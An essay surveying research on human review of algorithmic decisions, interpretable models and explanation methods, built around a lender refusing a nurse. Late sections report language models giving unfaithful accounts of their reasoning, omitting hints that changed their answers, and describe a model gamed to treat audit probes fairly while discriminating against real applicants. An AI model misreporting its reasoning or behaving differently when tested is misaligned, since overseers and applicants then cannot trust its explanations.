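Some people will pass every check and still be badly misjudged. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, argue that this is unavoidable: anyone who could list a rule's exceptions in advance would simply correct the rule. They describe four ways in which exceptions arise, and each calls for a different safeguard:

| Why the rule doesn't fit | Cen and Raghavan's example | Possible safeguard |
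|---|---|---|
| The data include too few similar people | A medical condition that appears only once in a dataset | A confidence interval or a distance test |
| The model is too simple for the pattern | A straight line fitted to a curve | More questions, or a more complex model |
| The new population is different | An American criminal-justice model applied in Britain | A range or distance test, if the columns show the difference |
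| The data omit a relevant fact | An admissions rule that ignores work experience | A reviewer who can ask for more information |

Under the right they propose, a decision-maker may not assume that a rule suits a particular person. It must first take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, and it must take more care when the decision could do more harm. They compare this with a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because courts had to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

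Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to weigh the possible harm, how much information about the person the rule uses, and how uncertain the prediction remains. Collecting more information isn't always enough. If a medical model adds a patient's height and weight at every age, there may be hardly any past patients who match. Some uncertainty also remains whatever data is collected. In an extreme thought experiment, the state must decide at birth whether to confine a child for life because the child might commit murder. Even a rule that used everything knowable about the newborn wouldn't justify confinement.

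The right is different from a right to a correct decision. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate it even when the sentence was correct, while a careful decision-maker could respect it and still make a mistake. The right is therefore useful to people who can't prove an error. A lender that refuses the nurse never learns whether she would have repaid, but she could still show that it ignored the uncertainty in its prediction.

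To challenge a decision, she would first have to show that the lender had failed to properly consider harm, individual circumstances or uncertainty. The lender could reply that a different procedure would cost too much or harm other people. She could then propose an alternative that avoids those problems. Cen and Raghavan adapt these steps from American employment discrimination law.

Their best reason for singling out data-driven rules is scale. If one employer misjudges a job applicant, another may not, but software used by many employers can reject the same person at all of them. This applies to a readable tree as much as to a neural network. They also argue that people find data-driven rules hard to understand or predict, which is much less true of a tree with three questions.

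The proposal is less helpful when both options could cause serious harm. Cen and Raghavan advise choosing the less harmful option when uncertainty is too high, but a loan that an applicant can't repay may hurt them more than a refusal. In kidney allocation, protecting one patient's place in the queue may waste an organ that would have helped another. Cen and Raghavan leave how to measure harm to other work, so the right sets no threshold for how certain a decision-maker has to be.

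To respect the right, the lender would at least have to give wrongful refusals more weight, which would send cases from more of the refusing leaves to an officer. It would also have to let applicants request a review themselves. The 18 people who would succeed in a leaf where almost everyone else fails can't rely on the tree to escalate their cases, so they need a way to reach an officer and explain what the tree left out.

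## Do people decide the escalated cases well?

Suppose a loan officer who reads every file is wrong about 8 of every 100 applicants. If 12 of the 100 are hard cases and she is wrong about 35% of those, they produce about four of her eight errors, and she is wrong about only 4% of the other 88. If the lender escalates only the hard cases to her, her error rate on the files she reads rises from 8% to 35%.

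At that rate, she would make more errors than the tree does in the leaf for short credit records, where it misjudges 30% of applicants. Escalating that leaf would then add errors as well as costs. Whether escalation helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the model sends, which few studies have measured.

Most research covers checking, in which the model recommends a decision on every case and a person accepts or overrides it. The results don't automatically apply to escalation, because escalated cases are hard, while most cases a checker sees are easy. A checker may also rely on the model's recommendation, which an officer deciding an escalated case may not see.

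### Deciding what the model declines

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested escalation on the task of detecting animals in wildlife camera photographs from the Serengeti. Overall, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers set the model to escalate about 1% of the pictures and showed 80 of these to 198 online participants. When the participants were told nothing about the model's output, they were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

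The participants were not the same people as the volunteers, but the pictures were clearly harder, since the model classified 97.8% of those it kept correctly and only 57.7% of those it passed on. People and model also tended to fail on the same pictures. Participants who didn't see the model's prediction correctly classified 66.3% of the pictures it had got right and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The researchers had chosen the 80 pictures so that the model classified about half correctly. Reweighting the participants' results to match the model's 57.7% accuracy on all the pictures it passed on gives them about 60%, so people probably improved on the model by only a couple of percentage points.

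The participants' accuracy rose to 61.9% when they learned that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. When they saw only its prediction and it was wrong, their accuracy on those pictures fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing. A lender might therefore tell the officer that the tree escalated the case, but not what it predicted.

That notice can have side effects, however. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients had acute breathing failure, which can have any combination of three common causes, each with its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI. In the next six, about half of them saw all of a model's predictions. The others saw a notice that "the model defers to you" in place of its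 wrong predictions and a few of its correct ones. For the causes on which the model deferred or would have deferred, the results were:

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions, nearly all wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
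| A notice that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The difference between 62% and 55% could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments is statistically significant. The clinicians may have taken the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference. The model still showed its predictions for the other causes, which may have drawn attention away from the one it left undecided. The effect may be weaker for a loan officer, because the tree leaves the whole file undecided, but the officer could easily read "the tree would not decide" as a warning about the nurse.

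The experiment can't show whether escalation beats leaving the case to the model, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to pick out the wrong predictions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a hand-over rule that a real system could use. More than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small language model, answered questions about science, factual claims, long texts and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right 28.4% of the time. Over the full test set, the best hand-over rule produced 69.3% correct answers, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

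People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The participants were not experts, and many of the questions need expert knowledge, so an experienced loan officer should compare better with a tree than the participants did with GPT-5-mini. Still, the result shows that a model's uncertainty about a case doesn't mean a person will do better.

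### Checking every recommendation

There is much more evidence on checking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the model's output.

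The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the model, combining the two gave a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the model was better, the combination lost 0.54 compared with the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which the model was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
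|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task also seem to know better when to trust a model. If so, a lender can't make up for a reviewer's lack of skill by giving her a good model to check.

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to collect 420 papers on newer, generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, although fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included results for the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the earlier review had split the work in advance, too few for a clear result. Escalation splits the work by applicant instead of by subtask, so this finding supports it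 only indirectly at best.

Automation bias is one reason why human checking works less well than hoped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

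Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

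Escalation without a recommendation avoids this source of error, but the officer never sees the cases where the model is confident but wrong. A person checking the model's decisions might catch some of them.

### Bail judges and risk scores

American bail judges often see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and they can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or face a new arrest, even if she judges each person well. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from the records of judges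 who released more people. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random.

Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

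The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Similarly, a loan officer reviewing the nurse's application might ask for her foreign credit record, or might judge her by the last recent arrival who defaulted.

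A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to suggest the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1,900 bail hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw a recommendation based mainly on the defendant's age and criminal history. When the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced this to 24.5%, but the judge made wrong decisions just as often. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge.

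A difference in how the two studies treat strictness helps reconcile their results. The Dane County system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues count needless bail as an error, so a stricter system can score worse than the judge even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. The Angelova study removes differences in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. Both studies test how well people check an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, concludes that such algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

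### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best example of successful checking. They take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the true values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the staff had seen.

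When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators' findings supported these choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, but for 15% of the other families with displayed scores in this range.

Staff were less successful when the fault made a score too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation for these calls. They sent 66% of all calls with the label for investigation, and 57% of those that had it only because of the fault.

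De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff had heard the call, could open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They can't say whether people trained with the tool would do as well. The staff could also catch the tool's faults because they could look up the facts it had lost. An officer who studies the same few columns as the tree doesn't have that extra information.

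### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Washington State, for example, allows agencies to use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if there is "meaningful human review". Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look safe enough to adopt. When a tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved its output.

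Green would still allow algorithms with human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The Allegheny screeners are a counterexample to the claim about people's abilities, and the Dane County judge did better than the tool. But both cases are compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency with such evidence could present it. A defender of escalation can also reply that Green's evidence concerns people who check recommendations. This reply would be stronger if the experiments on escalation had produced better results. So far, they give a lender no reason to skip the test Green proposes and rely on its officers without first measuring how well they decide.

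The argument about legitimacy applies to escalation too. A lender that escalates 12% of applicants can advertise that people decide the difficult cases. But no officer sees the files of applicants with a missed payment. The tree refuses them all, including the 30 in every 200 who would have repaid.

### What does the officer need?

Having information that the model lacked probably matters most to how well people decide escalated cases. The Serengeti participants were given the same pictures as the model and mostly failed on the same ones. The Allegheny staff and the best bail judges had other facts to use. Before escalating a leaf, the lender should therefore ask what the officer could learn about those applicants that isn't in the tree's data. Whether seeing the tree's rules also helps her is a separate question.

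The officer also needs the authority to depart from usual practice without risking her job. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, probably because judges expect less blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the decision. An officer with an escalated file has no recommendation to point to if she is wrong. If her employer counts defaults against her but not wrongful refusals, refusing the nurse is safer for her.

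Supervisors can also undo an officer's decisions. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a law article, describes a tool that advised American immigration officers on detention. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Afterwards, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. Public pressure cannot replace sound incentives either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in missed court dates or new arrests.

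Feedback is hard to provide because the officer sees which of the people she approved default, but never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. Without correction, she may remember the defaults and become stricter. As in the bail research, the lender can assign escalated files to officers at random, then compare default rates among officers who approve similar shares of applicants to find out who judges well. It could also approve a small random sample of borderline refusals and see how many repay, which costs some money but produces evidence it can't get otherwise.

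Documented review times vary widely. Bondi and colleagues allow 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult wildlife picture. Jabbour and colleagues told clinicians that nine cases would take about 20 minutes, or just over two minutes each. Participants in the Pakistani trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. These figures come from experiments and planning estimates, and a loan file that requires a telephone call could take longer than any of them.

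Escalation gives people more time for each file because they read fewer of them. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut a month's work from 302 hours to three. This exaggerates the saving, since the 302 hours allow ten seconds for every picture. They give one second for an easy picture, and at that rate the full set would take about 33 hours, so the system would still save about nine-tenths of the work. Checking a model's advice can instead add work. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites evidence that experts spend considerable time reconciling their own judgement with advice that contradicts it, and that some organisations have abandoned tools for this reason.

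If a lender escalates 12% of a million applications a year, its officers have 120,000 files to review. At 20 minutes each, the files take 40,000 hours, which would occupy 25 officers working 1,600 hours a year. At two minutes each, two or three officers would be enough. The lender can describe the process as human review in either case, but nobody can obtain a foreign credit record in two minutes.

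The lender also needs enough officers for the files that arrive each day. An officer who works seven hours and spends 20 minutes on each file can read 21 a day. If 30 arrive, she has to cut her time to 14 minutes per file or let the backlog grow by nine files a day. After 20 working days, 180 files are waiting, which is more than eight days' work. A cap prevents this only if the lender has decided what happens to the files above it. It can hire more officers, tell applicants that they will have to wait, or let the tree decide cases in the leaves where officers improve least on its decisions. If its software refuses any application left unopened for two weeks, the nurse will be refused just as she would be by a tree with no escalation, but two weeks later.

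## Does a readable model reveal errors that an explained neural network hides?

Escalation can't correct the tree's errors in cases it decides without a human, so someone has to find those errors in the model itself. That could be a developer, who needs to know how the model treats everyone; an official reviewing a decision, who needs to know whether the model is wrong about that case; or an applicant contesting a refusal, who needs to know which fact to correct or dispute. A model can be readable enough for one of them but not for the others.

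### How asthma came to look safe

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. It also reports that a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced a surprising one, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real.

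Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. Suppose 20% would have died without it and 6% died with it. The records would show a death rate of 6% for asthmatics, compared with about 11% for all patients. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send asthmatics home would withhold the care that had lowered their death rate. Tests on other past patients wouldn't reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022) notes that a model that learns this pattern suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under normal care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

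The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have removed the asthma column and retrained the networks, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could change its weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 patients and fitted a readable model of the same kind as the EBM, made up of 46 curves and ten grids. It predicted slightly better than a random forest (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846). The model still showed the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and the original project had missed both. The curve for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between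 40 and 120, because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

The case is good evidence that developers can find errors by reading a model if they can also ask someone who knows how the data arose. It doesn't show that an explained network would have hidden the error, because the developers never tried an explanation method. A modern method might well have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

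This error could also be harder to see in a tree than in a sum of curves. A tree with three questions might not include one about asthma, so asthmatics would be sent home along with other patients who gave the same answers. The developer would see no strange rule and would have to notice the missing question.

### Do officials catch mistakes in a model they can read?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of two or eight facts about the apartment, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

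People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-fact version. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

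Too much information seems to have been the cause. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the readable and opaque versions almost disappeared.

A lender could therefore ask officers to assess the file before seeing the tree's decision, and tell them which facts are unusual. Neither step requires a readable model. The participants were members of the public using a weighted sum, so loan officers with a short tree might do better. But a later experiment on forecasting demand for rental bikes, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), also found no clear benefit. People with a readable model had a lower average error (109 against 116),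 but the difference could be due to chance.

### How large a tree can people follow?

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave people three kinds of model and asked them to work out each model's answer for one case. They then changed one input slightly and asked what the answer would be. An applicant would face the same two tasks if she wanted to check a refusal and find out whether a corrected fact would reverse it. These are the results for 930 participants:

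| Model | Worked out the answer | Got the changed case right | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each task. The network had a single hidden layer of three units, and some people still needed more than 30 minutes for it, so nobody could check a network of realistic size this way. Participants did much better with trees, but over a third got at least one answer wrong. Their accuracy with trees also fell as the number of steps increased.

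How hard a decision tree is to understand seems to depend more on the length of the path than on the size of the tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people questions about trees with up to 11 leaves. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question best predicted how hard people found it. An applicant may therefore be able to use a large tree if her own path is short, while a developer has to read every branch.

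In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), several members of the public couldn't follow a decision tree with only two layers of questions, and one suggested marking the reader's own position on it. People's preferences are also a poor guide to what they understand. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted a computer agent's actions more accurately from a tree than from text, but rated a version of the text more useful.

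Some simple rules, like the one about ten warning signs, need a very large tree. If a lender's best rule is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed their savings, a tree can only approximate it with a long series of thresholds: debts above $5,000 and savings below $5,000, debts above $6,000 and savings below $6,000, and so on. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes such rules as no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights. The developer can fix this by adding a column for savings minus debts.

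### How after-the-fact explanations work

Suppose an opaque model uses only two facts, and its scores match the default rates of the lender's 600 past borrowers:

| | Record under two years | Record of two years or more |
|---|---|---|
| **No missed payment** | 30% | 2% |
| **Missed payment** | 84% | 86% |

The lender refuses anyone above 25%, so it refuses the nurse, who scores 30%. Three common methods would explain this differently.

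SHAP divides the difference between her score and the average score among the columns. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. For column i out of n,

SHAP score = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other columns, |S| is the number of columns in it, and v(S) is the average score of people who match the nurse on those columns. In effect, the method reveals her facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each fact makes:

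1. The average score of all 600 borrowers is 39%.
2. If her payment history comes first, the average falls to 16%, a change of −23 points. Her short record then raises it to 30%, a change of +14.
3. If her short record comes first, the average rises to 48%, a change of +9. Her payment history then lowers it to 30%, a change of −18.
4. The averages are −20.5 for her payment history and +11.5 for her short record. They add up to −9, the difference between 30% and 39%.

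With 150 columns there are far too many orders to try, so the program estimates the result.

LIME invents cases similar to the nurse's, gets the model's score for each, and fits a formula to the scores that adds or subtracts points for each fact. Cases more similar to hers count more in the fit, and the explanation depends on how much more, a setting she never sees. Suppose her own case has a weight of 1 and each changed fact halves the weight. The formula then adds 64 points for a missed payment and subtracts 18 for a long record. If each changed fact instead cut the weight to a tenth, the formula would subtract about 25 for the long record.

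A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. In this case, the change is a record of at least two years, which would lower the nurse's score to 2%. The explanation is true of the model and easy for the lender to check, but the nurse can do nothing except wait.

All three methods identify the short record as the problem, but SHAP gives its largest number to her clean payment history, which helped her. SHAP's numbers measure how much each factor moved her score from the average, rather than why the lender refused her.

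### When explanations disagree or mislead

In the nurse's example, a long record lowers the score by 28 points for people with no missed payment and raises it by 2 for everyone else. Each method has to combine these effects into one number, and each does so differently. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies this kind of interaction and correlated columns as main sources of disagreement. It proposes dividing people into groups within which the methods agree, such as those with and without a missed payment, which is also the first split in the lender's tree.

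Chance adds to the disagreement because LIME usually works from a random sample of invented cases. In tests reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

SHAP can also give a score of zero to the only fact that affects a person's result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no facts. If the first fact is "yes", the output is always 1. If it is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second fact is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For someone with "yes" to both, only the first fact affects the output. But learning the first fact raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is learned before the second, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is learned after. The two changes cancel out, so the first fact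 scores 0, while the irrelevant second fact scores 0.25.

Researchers built these examples to produce this result, so the examples don't show how often it happens in practice. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) still advises against SHAP's standard definition, because nobody knows when it will mislead. Létoffé and colleagues propose a corrected score based on whether a set of facts is enough to guarantee the decision. In the nurse's case, a short record guarantees refusal whatever her payment history, so the short record would get all the weight. The corrected score fixes the definition, but it still has to be computed for models much larger than these examples.

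Models that make the same predictions can also have different explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared such models on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, SHAP ranked the columns substantially differently. Most of the disagreement was between different kinds of model, such as boosted trees and logistic regression. Both explanations may be correct, since two models, including two readable trees, can reach the same answer in different ways. But a lender could exploit this by choosing, from several equally accurate models, the one whose explanations are easiest to defend.

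An explanation can hide discrimination even if every statement in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 people its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant information.

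People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. That information included accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 raised concerns about race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that saw more, and nobody in any group worked out the rule. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

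This is the best evidence here for readability, because the model's actual rule fits in one sentence. The researchers didn't test whether people who saw that sentence would notice the problem, but most probably would. The experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP or LIME, since the researchers deliberately left out measures of each column's importance. A dishonest lender could also make those methods give misleading explanations. LIME's invented cases may look unlike real applicants, so a lender could build a model that detects them and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people.

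### What can the applicant do with an explanation?

An applicant may have a legal right to an explanation, but she also needs one she can act on. Chen and colleagues describe two notices that a credit agency might send the same person. One lists her low use of available credit as a strength, and the other says that having fewer than five open accounts can make her look risky. She can't tell whether opening an account would help, because neither notice shows how the score combines the two facts.

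The three-question tree shows the nurse which answer stopped her and which facts it doesn't use. A counterfactual from an opaque model may show her what to change, but not which facts the model leaves out. For that she would need a full list of the model's inputs, which a lender could publish without making the model readable.

Readable rules help the nurse only if someone shows them to her in a usable form. Even officials have sometimes failed to explain a written rule they were applying. She needs to see her own path through the tree, the data used at each question, and the name of someone who can correct an error. If her path were marked, she wouldn't have to understand the branches that don't concern her.

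### Networks that show part of their working

Some networks first predict named concepts, such as "permanent job" or "irregular mass", and then use only those concepts to reach a decision. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more without making them more accurate. Their agreement reflected how well the model performed only when they could correct the concepts. So if a network extracts facts from the nurse's contract, she or the officer should be able to correct them and see how the result changes.

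Mishra and colleagues' experiment, in which 240 people judged used-car prices, shows why intermediate results may not help reviewers. Some participants saw the model's overall advice along with two separate assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although it was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made no difference.

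Another approach is to break a network's internal signals into simpler features and label each with a rule. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) does this for tabular data, so that the final score is a weighted sum of the labelled features. On an accuracy measure that weights each outcome equally, its network scored 0.634 at recognising gestures, compared with 0.448 for a decision tree and 0.638 for XGBoost. Its lead over the tree was much smaller for predicting income, at 0.795 to 0.787.

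Income predictions used about 29 features on average, and predictions of forest type used 115. A separate program explains the features after the fact by fitting labels to them. One label on the income data, "female, aged 18 or under, working fewer than 25 hours a week", covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate that feature. For some features the program finds no rule. A developer might learn a lot from this network, but an applicant couldn't rely on the labels to check her refusal.

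Researchers can also trace computations inside a language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the answer roughly, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

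A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that text may leave out what decided the answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a lender can't assume that a fluent paragraph about the nurse gives the real reason for refusing her.

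Written explanations can also make reviewers less careful. In the clinical experiment in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), people given wrong AI advice were about six percentage points less accurate when the advice came with a written explanation than when it came with a highlighted image.

Better tests of these methods need cases where researchers know the true reasons for a decision. *Pando* (2026) creates such cases by training language models to follow hidden decision trees that use up to four of ten named facts, then checks whether a method can find which facts the tree uses. A lender could run a similar test on its own explanation tool before showing the results to applicants.

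### Are people any easier to read?

Defenders of neural networks reply that human decision-makers are black boxes too. A loan officer can't observe how her own brain works, and the reasons she writes down may be ones she came up with after deciding. They argue that society applies a double standard if it accepts her decisions but demands more from a network.

This objection has force when the only alternative to the network is an unaided officer. It is much weaker when a readable tree would predict about as well as the network, because the officer's opacity gives the lender no reason to choose an opaque model over a readable one. Cen and Raghavan's point about scale also applies, since an error in the network affects every applicant whose case matches it.

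Defenders of human judgement add that an officer can answer questions, consider a new document and change her mind. These abilities help the nurse, but they don't prove that the officer's stated reasons are the true ones. A network is easier to examine in one respect, because the lender can change a single fact in 10,000 files, run them all again and measure the effect. An officer would get tired, remember the earlier files, or guess the purpose of the test.

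The objection also applies to a decision tree that escalates to an officer, because the hardest cases go to a person whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The lender can require officers to record the facts they relied on, and have a second officer decide a sample of files without seeing the first decision. It can also compare officers' decisions over time, as the researchers did with bail judges, to check whether an officer who writes "insufficient credit history" applies that reason in the same way to recent arrivals and other applicants.

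## Can a neural network hand over its uncertain cases too?

A lender could keep its neural network and still send the doubtful cases to an officer, so escalation is an advantage of the tree only if networks are worse at choosing those cases. The best evidence on how well networks choose them comes from breast cancer screening, where a Swedish trial used a network to set how much human attention each woman's images would get.

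### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which a network scored the images first. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the new procedure:

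1. The network gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score. From 8 upwards, the program also marks suspicious areas, which they are supposed to display only after reading the images themselves.
4. For roughly the riskiest 1%, they recall the woman for more tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
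5. If the software fails to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

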